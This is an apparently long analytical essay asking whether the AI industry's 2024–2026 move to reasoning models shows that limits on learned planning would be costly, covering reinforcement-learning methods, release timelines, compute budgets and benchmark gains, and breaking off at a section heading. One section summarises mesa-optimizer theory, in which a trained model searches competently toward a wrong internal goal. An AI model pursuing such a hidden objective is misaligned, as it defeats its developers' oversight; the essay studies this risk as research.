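# The AI industry's shift to reasoning models as evidence of demand for deliberation

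## Reasoning models and the argument from industry's choices

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write a long stretch of intermediate text before it answers. Between 2024 and 2026, nearly every leading AI developer moved to such models. Some people who worry about AI systems that plan have proposed limiting how much planning a model may do, where planning means choosing actions by representing possible futures and comparing them against a goal. The industry's shift seems to weaken the case for such limits. If companies competing for customers all chose longer reasoning, a company that gave it up would presumably suffer, and a rule requiring this would be hard to sustain. Whether that follows depends partly on how the models work and partly on how much anyone can learn from a company's choice.

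### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. One run of the network, called a forward pass, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, so a 200-token answer takes 200 forward passes. In most models every pass goes through the same stack of layers, so the number of sequential steps the network can carry out for each token is the same however hard the question is.

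Suppose someone asks for the smallest whole number that is divisible by 7 and leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The answer is 301. A model in a non-reasoning mode, without extended intermediate text, has to produce "301", or its first digits, in a single forward pass. It may well succeed, because the puzzle is old and the answer probably appeared in its training data. But if the model has to calculate the answer, it must do the whole calculation in that one pass.

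A model that writes a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, can work through the problem in steps. It can write that 60 is the smallest number divisible by 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the candidates are 61, 121, 181, 241, 301 and so on. It can then divide each candidate by 7. The first four leave remainders of 5, 2, 6 and 3, and 301 leaves none. Each line becomes input to later passes. The tests need the list of candidates and the list needs the 60, so this is serial computation, in which each step depends on the result of an earlier one. A later section covers proven results about which problems need more of these steps than one pass supplies. From here on, "deliberation" means extended serial computation before an answer or action, whatever form it takes.

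Researchers first got chains of thought out of ordinary models by asking for them, with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Reasoning models write long ones by habit, and the habit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards some outputs and adjusts the network to make them more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out one influential recipe. The researchers started from a base model and gave it a template asking for reasoning first and an answer second. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. A program then scored every attempt by fixed rules: it compared a mathematical answer with the known one, or ran a piece of code against test cases, and gave credit for keeping to the format. The training program turned each score into an "advantage":

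A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same question. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (ignoring format), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong attempts. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting those probabilities, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

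This reward did not depend on length or method, but responses grew steadily during training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to write "wait" and go back over its own work. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers capped responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps and then doubled the cap, and both accuracy and response length jumped at that point. The jump is what one would expect if the cap had been limiting the model, but a jump within a single run is a poor measure of how much the extra length helped.

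This first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. So at least one developer has accepted a constraint on reasoning despite a small loss in performance.

The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as an improvement on methods that need human feedback and says developers often use it. It requires problems with checkable answers. R1-Zero's training concentrated on such problems, and its performance in writing and open-ended question answering was limited. DeepSeek used other kinds of training data and reward to cover those tasks in R1.

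### Why anyone would limit planning

The theoretical case for limits is older than reasoning models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) asks when training might produce a system that does its own optimization. The paper calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no search, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible settings of the network. If the trained network also searches, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer.

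"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that nobody writes the mesa-optimizer's objective directly, and that training only checks that the network's outputs score well. Its example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might have acquired the objective "reach doors" or "reach red things", and its training record would look the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to the wrong place. The main reason to want less learned planning is that a system that searches can pursue the wrong goal with skill, whereas one that ran on fixed habits might simply fail.

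Several conditions make mesa-optimizers more likely, on their account, and the one they develop furthest is variety in the task. Suppose an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself uses up f(x) of that budget, and the remainder goes into tuning habits for the N situations. Each situation then receives

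(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this sum largest. Say that one more bit of search costs 50 bits of training. With 10 situations, each of them loses 5 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search, a bad bargain. With 1,000 situations each loses only 0.05, and search wins easily. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and they offered theoretical considerations in place of experiments.

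Pressure towards compact solutions also favors learned optimizers, because a general procedure for solving mazes takes less space to encode than every turn of one long maze. Large networks favor them too, as does training on tasks that involve predicting people, who often act as optimizers themselves. The remaining condition is memory, because a system that can save intermediate results and return to them effectively has more time to finish a search before it must answer.

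Hubinger and colleagues also hypothesized that penalizing computing time during training would make mesa-optimizers less likely, because it would favour working out good habits in advance over leaving the search to the network. By contrast, a chain of thought gives a model both memory and time, and a reward that depends only on the final answer and its format doesn't penalize the use of either. They also observed, in 2019, that developers used vastly more computation to train most models than to run them, which favoured habits over search. Reasoning models increase the amount used to run them, known as inference-time compute, because they do more computation while answering.

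None of this shows that reasoning models are mesa-optimizers. The chain of thought about 301 does search through candidates and test them against a criterion, but it compares numbers, not courses of action, and a written search does not necessarily mean that the network has an objective of its own. The time penalty also has a drawback, even in theory. Hubinger and colleagues called it a "double-edged sword" because a network that must save time may adopt a stand-in that takes less computation than the goal its developers set. A penalty could therefore reduce the number of mesa-optimizers but leave those that remain less aligned with the developers' goal.

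Another suggestion is for programmers to write the search themselves, as they do in game-playing systems that combine a hand-written search through possible moves with a network trained to evaluate positions. The stronger this search is, the less the network gains by learning its own. Developers could also train the objective directly in such a design, although what the network learned about the objective might still be wrong in unfamiliar situations. This option makes it harder to estimate how much would be lost by limiting learned planning, because a developer might keep a model from learning to plan and still recover some of the benefit with search that engineers can inspect.

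### What a choice reveals

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from what they choose. Paul Samuelson proposed the idea in 1938, when economists were struggling to define or measure satisfaction. If a buyer chooses bundle x when bundle y was also affordable, we infer that the buyer ranks x above y. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), Samuelson recalled that he wanted claims that observed prices and quantities could refute. The basic test needs only two observations. Someone who picks x when y is cheaper, and on another occasion picks y when x is cheaper, cannot be maximizing one fixed ranking.

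A purchase reveals an order of preference. Samuelson described the underlying notion as a better-or-worse ranking with no numerical indication of how much better or worse. Suppose two customers can each buy a reasoning model for $20 a month or a plain one for $15. Both value the plain model at $24 a month, which would leave them a surplus of $9. The first values the reasoning model at $30, for a surplus of $10, and the second values it at $300, for a surplus of $280. Both buy the reasoning model, so their receipts are identical. If it were withdrawn, the first would lose $1 a month in surplus and the second $271. An observer could tell them apart by raising its price, since the first would switch to the plain model above $21 and the second above $291. The original purchase shows only that each customer values the reasoning model at least $5 a month more than the plain one.

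Even the order of preferences is open to dispute. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choice need not reflect preference at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a polite dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when there is also an orange, although she likes apples just as much on both occasions. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can even tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside it, to objectives, values or norms. The encyclopedia also credits Daniel Hausman with the argument that a complex choice depends on what the chooser expects to result from it. A developer could therefore adopt long reasoning because of a forecast of demand that later proved wrong.

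Part of Sen's objection is weaker when the chooser is a company. A company has no private liking for apples that politeness might hide, and economists usually take its objective to be profit. *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models* (Varian, 1990) gives the corresponding test, which is that the firm's choice must have earned at least as much, at the prices of the time, as any other feasible choice. Varian also recommends measuring the size of a failure. For example, a firm that earned $100 million when another option would have earned $112 million could have earned 12% more. An argument about penalties needs a figure like this, but calculating it requires an estimate of what the alternative would have earned. Varian also cautions that if a firm's later choices would have been more profitable earlier, the likely explanation is that the technology was not yet available. A developer that sold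 plain models in 2023 and reasoning models in 2025 may therefore have had the same objective throughout.

When a developer has rivals, its profit from each option depends on what they do. The table shows invented profits for one of two identical developers.

| | Rival uses long reasoning | Rival accepts a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer uses long reasoning | 8 | 12 |
| Developer accepts a limit | 5 | 10 |

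Long reasoning earns each developer more whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and earn 16 between them. A developer that accepted the limit alone would drop to 5 while its rival rose to 12. This loss of competitive position is the unilateral penalty. If both accepted the limit, they would earn 20 instead of 16, perhaps because much of the benefit of long reasoning came from taking customers from each other while both paid for the computation. The shared penalty, which is the total that all developers lose when all accept the same limit, would then be negative. If each developer earned 6 instead of 10 under a joint limit, both would still choose long reasoning, but the joint limit would reduce their total from 16 to 12. An outsider who saw only the developers' choices could not tell which of the two cases applied.

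### The argument in four premises

Put in full, the argument from the industry's shift needs four claims, and different evidence would tell against each.

1. Developers who were free to choose moved to reasoning models. The release record would count against this if leading developers had kept investing mainly in models that answer at once, or if the apparent shift were mostly a change of labels. Signs of constraint would count too. A developer that copied a leader because its investors expected it to, with no view of its own about the benefits, adds little to what the leader's choice already showed.

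2. They moved because longer reasoning gives results that customers pay for. Controlled comparisons could undermine this by finding little improvement on the work customers actually bring, and so could customers who switch the reasoning off or refuse to pay extra for it. Another motive would also weaken it. DeepSeek used R1 to improve smaller models, so a developer might want long chains of thought as training material even if few customers asked for them.

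3. The gain depends on the planning that a limit would forbid. Deliberation can help without planning, for example by giving a model somewhere to keep intermediate results or a chance to catch a slip in arithmetic. Experiments that traced most of the improvement to such uses would count against the premise. So would a system that matched the results with search supplied from outside the network. A good deal turns on the limit itself, since a cap on all long reasoning forbids far more than a ban on learned planning does.

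4. A developer that gave up this gain would lose about that much against its rivals. The loss would be smaller if the developer could make up the difference by other means, such as more training, or if customers stayed for its prices, its speed or its reputation. It could also be much larger than the gain in quality, if customers flock to whichever model is slightly better. The best evidence would be a developer that held back while its rivals did not, together with a record of what happened to its sales.

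## What developers released and where they spent compute, 2024–2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model from a leading developer, on September 12, 2024. OpenAI's accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm taught the model to use its chain of thought, but does not explain the method in enough detail to reproduce it. Two plots in the post, which Lambert (2026) reproduces in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, show accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rising with the computation used for training and for answering. OpenAI's rivals therefore knew from the first day that the approach worked, though not exactly how, and eight of them followed with reasoning models of their own.

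| Developer | First reasoning release | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | R1, with its method | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
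| xAI | Grok 3, in Think mode | February 17, 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 |
| Mistral | Magistral | June 10, 2025 | 271 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8, 2026 | 573 |

The table includes previews but leaves out narrower models, such as one for mathematics that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in November 2024. Six of the eight followers released a reasoning model within five and a half months. Mistral, the leading French developer, took nine months, and Meta took nineteen.

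Reasoning models soon topped the rankings too. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, reports on its page *o1-preview* that the model ranked second of 71 when it came out. Epoch AI also lists the models that set a new high on its index of general capability. All nine from March 2025 to March 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, are reasoning models.

### From separate models to models that decide

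At first, reasoning came as a separate product. ChatGPT subscribers picked o1-preview from a menu and got a slow answer to every question. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, a guide for programmers who connect to several companies' models, says that o1 and o3-mini always reason internally and that programmers can only set the effort to low, medium or high.

Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was a hybrid that could answer at once or think first, and customers could limit the number of thinking tokens. Alibaba made its Qwen3 models hybrid in April 2025, but in July it returned to separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions after finding that combining the two modes reduced quality.

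Later designs left more of the decision to the model. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes the current arrangement, adaptive thinking, in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. The customer sets an effort level, which serves as guidance rather than a limit. The change is clear in the API settings that Anthropic's *Thinking* lists for each Claude model.

| Claude models | Thinking if the customer sets nothing | Can the customer switch it off? |
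|---|---|---|
| Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5 | Off | Yes |
| Opus and Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Off | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | On | Yes |
| Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | On | Only at high effort or below |
| Sonnet 5.5 | On | Only the thinking before an answer, at high effort or below |
| Opus 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | On | No |

Customers cannot turn off thinking in Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, and a request that tries to disable it returns an error. Under adaptive thinking, the model may still skip thinking for a simple request. Customers could also avoid thinking in Fable 5 by forcing the model to begin with a call to an outside tool, but Fable 5.1 and 5.2 no longer accept forced tool calls.

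The missing option to turn thinking off is limited evidence of demand for deliberation, because Anthropic may have removed it simply to avoid some complaints. Anthropic warns that with thinking disabled, Opus 5 sometimes writes out its tool calls as ordinary text or leaves internal formatting marks in its answers. Without thinking, Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs. Developers seem to be training these models mainly to work with thinking on, and the non-reasoning mode is now poorly supported. Switching thinking off in such a model therefore probably overstates what a developer would lose under a limit on thinking, because that developer would train its model to work without it.

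By contrast, according to Docker, OpenAI lets customers disable reasoning with the setting "none" on GPT-5.6 and later models, which should include the current flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra. Google earlier took an approach like Anthropic's with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, which let customers reduce thinking but not disable it. As of December 2026, all these companies sell reasoning in their best models, but they disagree about whether customers should be able to turn it off.

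### GPT-4.5 and the move of compute

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including the reinforcement learning that produces long chains of thought. For years, most progress came from pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that OpenAI increased pretraining compute by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4.

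OpenAI continued to scale pretraining with GPT-4.5, released on February 27, 2025. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called GPT-4.5 the company's last model without a chain of thought. The model used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and performed about as well as pretraining trends predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta had released within eight months of each other, so that improvements in technique would have little effect on the comparison. GPT-4.5 was on that trend or slightly above it.

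GPT-4.5's price was a problem. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists it at $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". Claude 3.6 Sonnet was smaller and also had no reasoning mode. On You's account, then, a cheaper model that also answered at once had already beaten GPT-4.5 where it mattered most, although people often describe GPT-4.5 as a defeat for models of that kind. OpenAI didn't quite keep Altman's promise. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1, which also had no chain of thought, and told programmers to move to it from GPT-4.5.

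GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI (2025), in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, although earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. This happened because post-training had become a less expensive way to improve models. Until 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training. The techniques behind reasoning models then made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pretraining. With illustrative budgets of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training, tripling the first costs another $400 million and tripling the second another $4 million.

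Epoch AI also estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. This factor of ten is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same improvement without the new techniques. In the example, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

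OpenAI did not apply the new post-training to GPT-4.5 itself because experiments on larger models are slower and more expensive, good training problems were scarce, and the company was in a hurry. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI thinks a wish for lower running costs may also have contributed. Since much of this concerns timing, OpenAI might well have made the same choice if reasoning had been only modestly better than the alternative, as long as it was quicker.

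Part of this account can be checked against later disclosures about pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. If two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining made the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's reply, gives the figures, with capability measured on an index that Anthropic uses.

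| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Better pretraining put GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-4o by 10 points. With almost no change in pretraining loss, o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22. This fits a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that post-training drove the company's gains for 18 months. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also attributes much of o3's advantage over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

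The comparison cannot separate what o1 and o3 learned in training from the extra computation they use on each answer. Not all post-training is about reasoning, either. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and they score 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 could think before answering, so the 3-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came from something else, and some of the 7-point gain from 3.6 to 3.7 may have too.

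### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

As a baseline, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the compute used to train the model on which DeepSeek then built R1. Pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU hours and post-training took 5,000, or 0.2% of the total. V3 answers without an extended chain of thought, but it learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of early R1 models that used one. The total excludes the compute used for those models.

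By 2025 developers were using more compute for reasoning training, but still far less than for pretraining. The Decoder reported Epoch AI estimates that typical reasoning training used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure training compute. Grok 3 took more than 10²⁶ in total, at least a hundred times as much. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from a hundredth of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months. Each further increase would then require as much compute as a large pretraining run. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to last little more than a year.

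The most specific figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a code editor and trains models for it. According to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold for Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, and used more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the underlying model. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports, based on Cursor's launch graphic, that about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, released in May, went into Cursor's own additional training and reinforcement learning.

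These numbers probably overstate the share at a leading laboratory, because Cursor did not pretrain its own model. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company started from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had already trained and made freely available, and continued its pretraining. The 85% therefore includes some ordinary next-token prediction. Cursor also says it is now training a much larger model from scratch, which suggests it still considers pretraining worthwhile.

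Any such share has two further problems as a measure of demand for deliberation. First, reinforcement learning teaches a model many things besides thinking longer, such as using tools, following instructions and writing in a certain style, and Composer 2.5's training covered all of these. Second, the final training run uses only a small part of a developer's research compute, as Epoch AI found at all three companies it examined (OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax). Most of the rest goes to experiments whose purpose outsiders can't see.

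Reinforcement learning went from a negligible expense to a major one. Lambert, who runs a laboratory that builds open models, compared complete frontier post-training in November 2026 to pretraining at the start of 2023, because so few groups could still afford it.

### Developers who moved late or kept fast models

If long reasoning were indispensable, developers that did without it should have suffered, and Meta looks like the best example. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, neither of which was a reasoning model. They disappointed many of the programmers who had built on earlier versions. Meta never generally released a third, far larger model, Behemoth. Within a few months it had set up a new laboratory under new leadership, which released a reasoning model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

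But Llama 4 had other problems. Meta had advertised Maverick's rank on a popular leaderboard using a version tuned for conversation, and lost credibility when people noticed that the public version was different. Epoch AI observes that Behemoth did not clearly outperform rivals' best models despite its unusually large training budget, which suggests problems in the training as well as the lack of reasoning. Meta's recovery with Muse Spark can't be credited to reasoning alone either, because Meta had also brought in new staff and rebuilt its pretraining process.

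Moonshot, by contrast, chose to release a model that answered without long thinking even though it already knew how to build a reasoning model. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, six months after Kimi k1.5, and did well, particularly among programmers who wanted a cheap model whose weights they could download and run themselves. Moonshot added K2 Thinking 118 days later. The firm evidently saw a market for both, and the order of the releases suggests that a good base model was the harder part to build. K2's training also included reinforcement learning, so that technique does not always lead to long chains of thought.

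DeepSeek continued to offer a non-reasoning option throughout. It sold V3 alongside R1, then merged the two in August 2025 into V3.1, which customers could run with or without reasoning. R1 had made DeepSeek famous, and the company's app briefly topped Apple's US download chart. But R1 was also free to use, open to download and widely reported to have cost little, and any of these might have attracted users.

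OpenAI, which started the shift to reasoning models, has also kept fast models in ChatGPT. GPT-5 launched with a router that selected either a fast model or a slower one. From November 2025 the fast models were called "Instant", although GPT-5.1 Instant could reason briefly before answering a hard question. OpenAI kept training and improving these models, whose main appeal was that they usually answered without a wait.

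Most developers added long reasoning to their products and kept quick answers. Anthropic was unusual in removing the choice between the two from its best models, and it did so late in the period. The record is much stronger evidence that developers wanted to offer reasoning than that they thought every customer needed it.

### Imitation

DeepSeek published its training recipe along with R1, so anyone with a good base model could try it. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek alternated reinforcement learning with training on written examples, which made the model's reasoning easier to read. Perhaps later developers copied the method because it was cheap, whether or not they had reason to think customers wanted it.

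Alibaba and Google released reasoning models before DeepSeek published its R1 method on January 20, 2025, and Moonshot released one the same day, so those models could not have been based on it. Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared 28 and 35 days later, which is very little time to train, test and launch a flagship model using DeepSeek's method. Mistral is more likely to have followed DeepSeek. It released Magistral 141 days after R1 and trained it with a modified form of the group-scoring method that DeepSeek had used.

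Imitation of o1 is much harder to rule out. All eight followers had seen OpenAI's plots before they released anything, and a company may copy the market leader simply because appearing to lag behind is dangerous. One developer's decision followed by eight reactions is weaker evidence than nine independent decisions would be, even if each of the eight ran its own experiments first, as they presumably did.

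The followers' later actions are more informative than their entry. If low cost had been the main reason, spending should have levelled off once the cheap gains were gone. Instead it rose. Cursor's twentyfold increase came a year after R1, and by late 2026 post-training had become too expensive for many laboratories. Developers have also taken steps to stop others from copying their models' reasoning. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Customers get at most a summary written by a different model, and some Claude models may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the answer. Anthropic says this is to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's use of R1 outputs to train V3 shows why a competitor would want such text, and a company would have little reason to guard it if reasoning were only a fashion.

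### Diminishing returns to pretraining

Perhaps developers turned to reasoning because pretraining had stopped working. If so, they chose the best remaining option, and a limit on reasoning might do less harm once pretraining started working again.

According to OpenAI's own data, pretraining progress was slow from 2022 to 2025. GPT-4.5, for example, used ten times the compute of GPT-4 and was a real improvement, but few customers would pay its price. That improvement was still on trend, so the returns to pretraining had not collapsed. Post-training offered more improvement per dollar because developers had hardly spent anything on it yet.

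Pretraining progress sped up again in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as confirmation that pretraining has not plateaued. Developers have not retreated from reasoning in response, which is some evidence that it was not a stopgap. Anthropic made thinking compulsory in more of its models that year, and OpenAI's flagship still reasons. The two methods seem to add to each other, since a better base model gives reinforcement learning more to build on.

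The explanation does weaken premise 1 in another way. Reasoning was a very cheap way to improve models in late 2024. In Epoch AI's example, a developer could get the same improvement for one-hundredth of the money by spending on post-training. Nearly any company would do that even if it valued the improvement only slightly, so the choice is poor evidence that the benefit was large.

A model that reasons for longer costs more to run on every request. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs, so developers must keep paying for those outputs. Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the effect of 100 times more computation at the time of answering. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly and that the data behind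 the estimate are thin. Either way, developers or their customers have kept paying for reasoning for two years, which is better evidence of its value than the initial switch was.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. One of Kaplan's objections, as oaoage summarizes it, is that such a cap would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A developer that accepted a limit on reasoning would presumably shift spending the other way, into pretraining, and in 2026 it would get a good deal more for its money than OpenAI got from GPT-4.5.

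### Competition for rank

Developers may also want reasoning models because they score well on benchmarks. High scores would attract investors, staff and press coverage even if customers' own work hardly benefited. Long reasoning improves results most in mathematics, science questions and programming puzzles, which made up much of the standard test set in 2024. OpenAI introduced o1 with its results in these subjects.

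Epoch AI's list of record-setting models partly supports this. Four of the nine are "Pro" versions (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro), which use extra computation on each answer and which OpenAI sells mainly to its highest-paying customers. OpenAI would have less reason to build them if it cared only about everyday use.

A developer that wanted only a high leaderboard ranking would have reason to offer a reasoning mode, but it could run the tests at maximum effort and leave thinking off for everyone else. Anthropic's API worked a little like that up to Opus 4.8, since thinking was off unless the customer turned it on. From Claude 5 onwards, thinking is on by default, which no leaderboard requires. Cursor's choices are also informative because it has to please people who use its model all day. It says that it worked on communication style and on matching effort to the task, which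 existing benchmarks measure poorly, and it still put most of its compute into further training.

None of this shows that customers would leave if developers removed reasoning. Developers can set defaults based on forecasts of demand, and Anthropic has technical reasons for keeping thinking on. Premise 1 holds in the sense that the leading developers chose reasoning freely and have kept it after the original reasons, a cheap opportunity and a period of slow progress in pretraining, had largely passed. Their release dates and budgets can't show how much they would lose by giving it up.

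## Experiments that vary how long a model reasons

Experiments give a closer estimate of that figure, because researchers can change how much a model reasons and compare its scores. The simplest design is to run the same model with reasoning on and then off. Nobody outside OpenAI could turn off o1's reasoning, so early estimates compared o1 with the model it was probably developed from.

### The gain measured in training compute

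*Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025, reports that o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 43 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and by 22 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. It is hard to tell from these scores how much the model improved, or whether it improved twice as much in mathematics as in science, because a point may be much easier to gain on one test than on another. In August 2025, Epoch AI converted such results into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

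1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its pretraining compute.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the non-reasoning model it was probably built from.
3. Find the amount of compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the compute used to train the non-reasoning model.

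Suppose the curve predicts 30% for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, 50% for 10²⁵ and 70% for 10²⁶. The original model used 10²⁵ operations and scores 50%, while its reasoning version scores 70%. Reaching 70% by pretraining alone would take 10²⁶ operations, so the gain is 10x. If the reasoning version had scored 60%, the gain would be about 3x.

Epoch AI estimated that the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 at its high effort setting on GPQA Diamond was equivalent to using about 9x as much training compute. It repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems and with other pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The results ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from.

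Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a hybrid model, with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With thinking off, 3.7 Sonnet still showed about half of the total gain over 3.5 Sonnet. The gains multiply, so a 10x gain split evenly is about 3x from training and 3x from longer thinking. On these numbers, limiting only thinking time would cut a developer's gain from 10x to about 3x, and limiting reasoning training as well would remove the whole gain.

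Part of the training effect may come from longer answers, because even without extended thinking, 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation also assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Anthropic had called 3.7 Sonnet an upgraded version of the older model, which gives the assumption some support but doesn't rule out other improvements.

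Epoch AI calls several features of its own method "quite suspicious". It had few models to fit, and some of them may have been trained on the test questions. It was also unsure of the pairings, since o3, for example, may have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The gain depends on how long the model may think, and versions of 3.7 Sonnet with larger token budgets tended to show larger gains. The curve also doesn't account for progress in pretraining methods. Newer models in a family score higher partly because of better methods, so attributing the whole improvement to compute understates the compute needed to reach a high score, which would make the estimates too low.

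The gains also varied by test. With a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens, 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on the other mathematics test, while Anthropic's gained less on it. I conclude from these results only that the gain on mathematics and science was large, probably several-fold.

A developer couldn't necessarily match a 10x gain by doing more pretraining. Epoch AI notes that the larger equivalent training runs may be impossible, because there isn't enough text in the world to support them.

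Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This gap somewhat overstates the effect of reasoning, because developers focused on reasoning models in those years. Non-reasoning models would presumably have improved faster if they had been the main product.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

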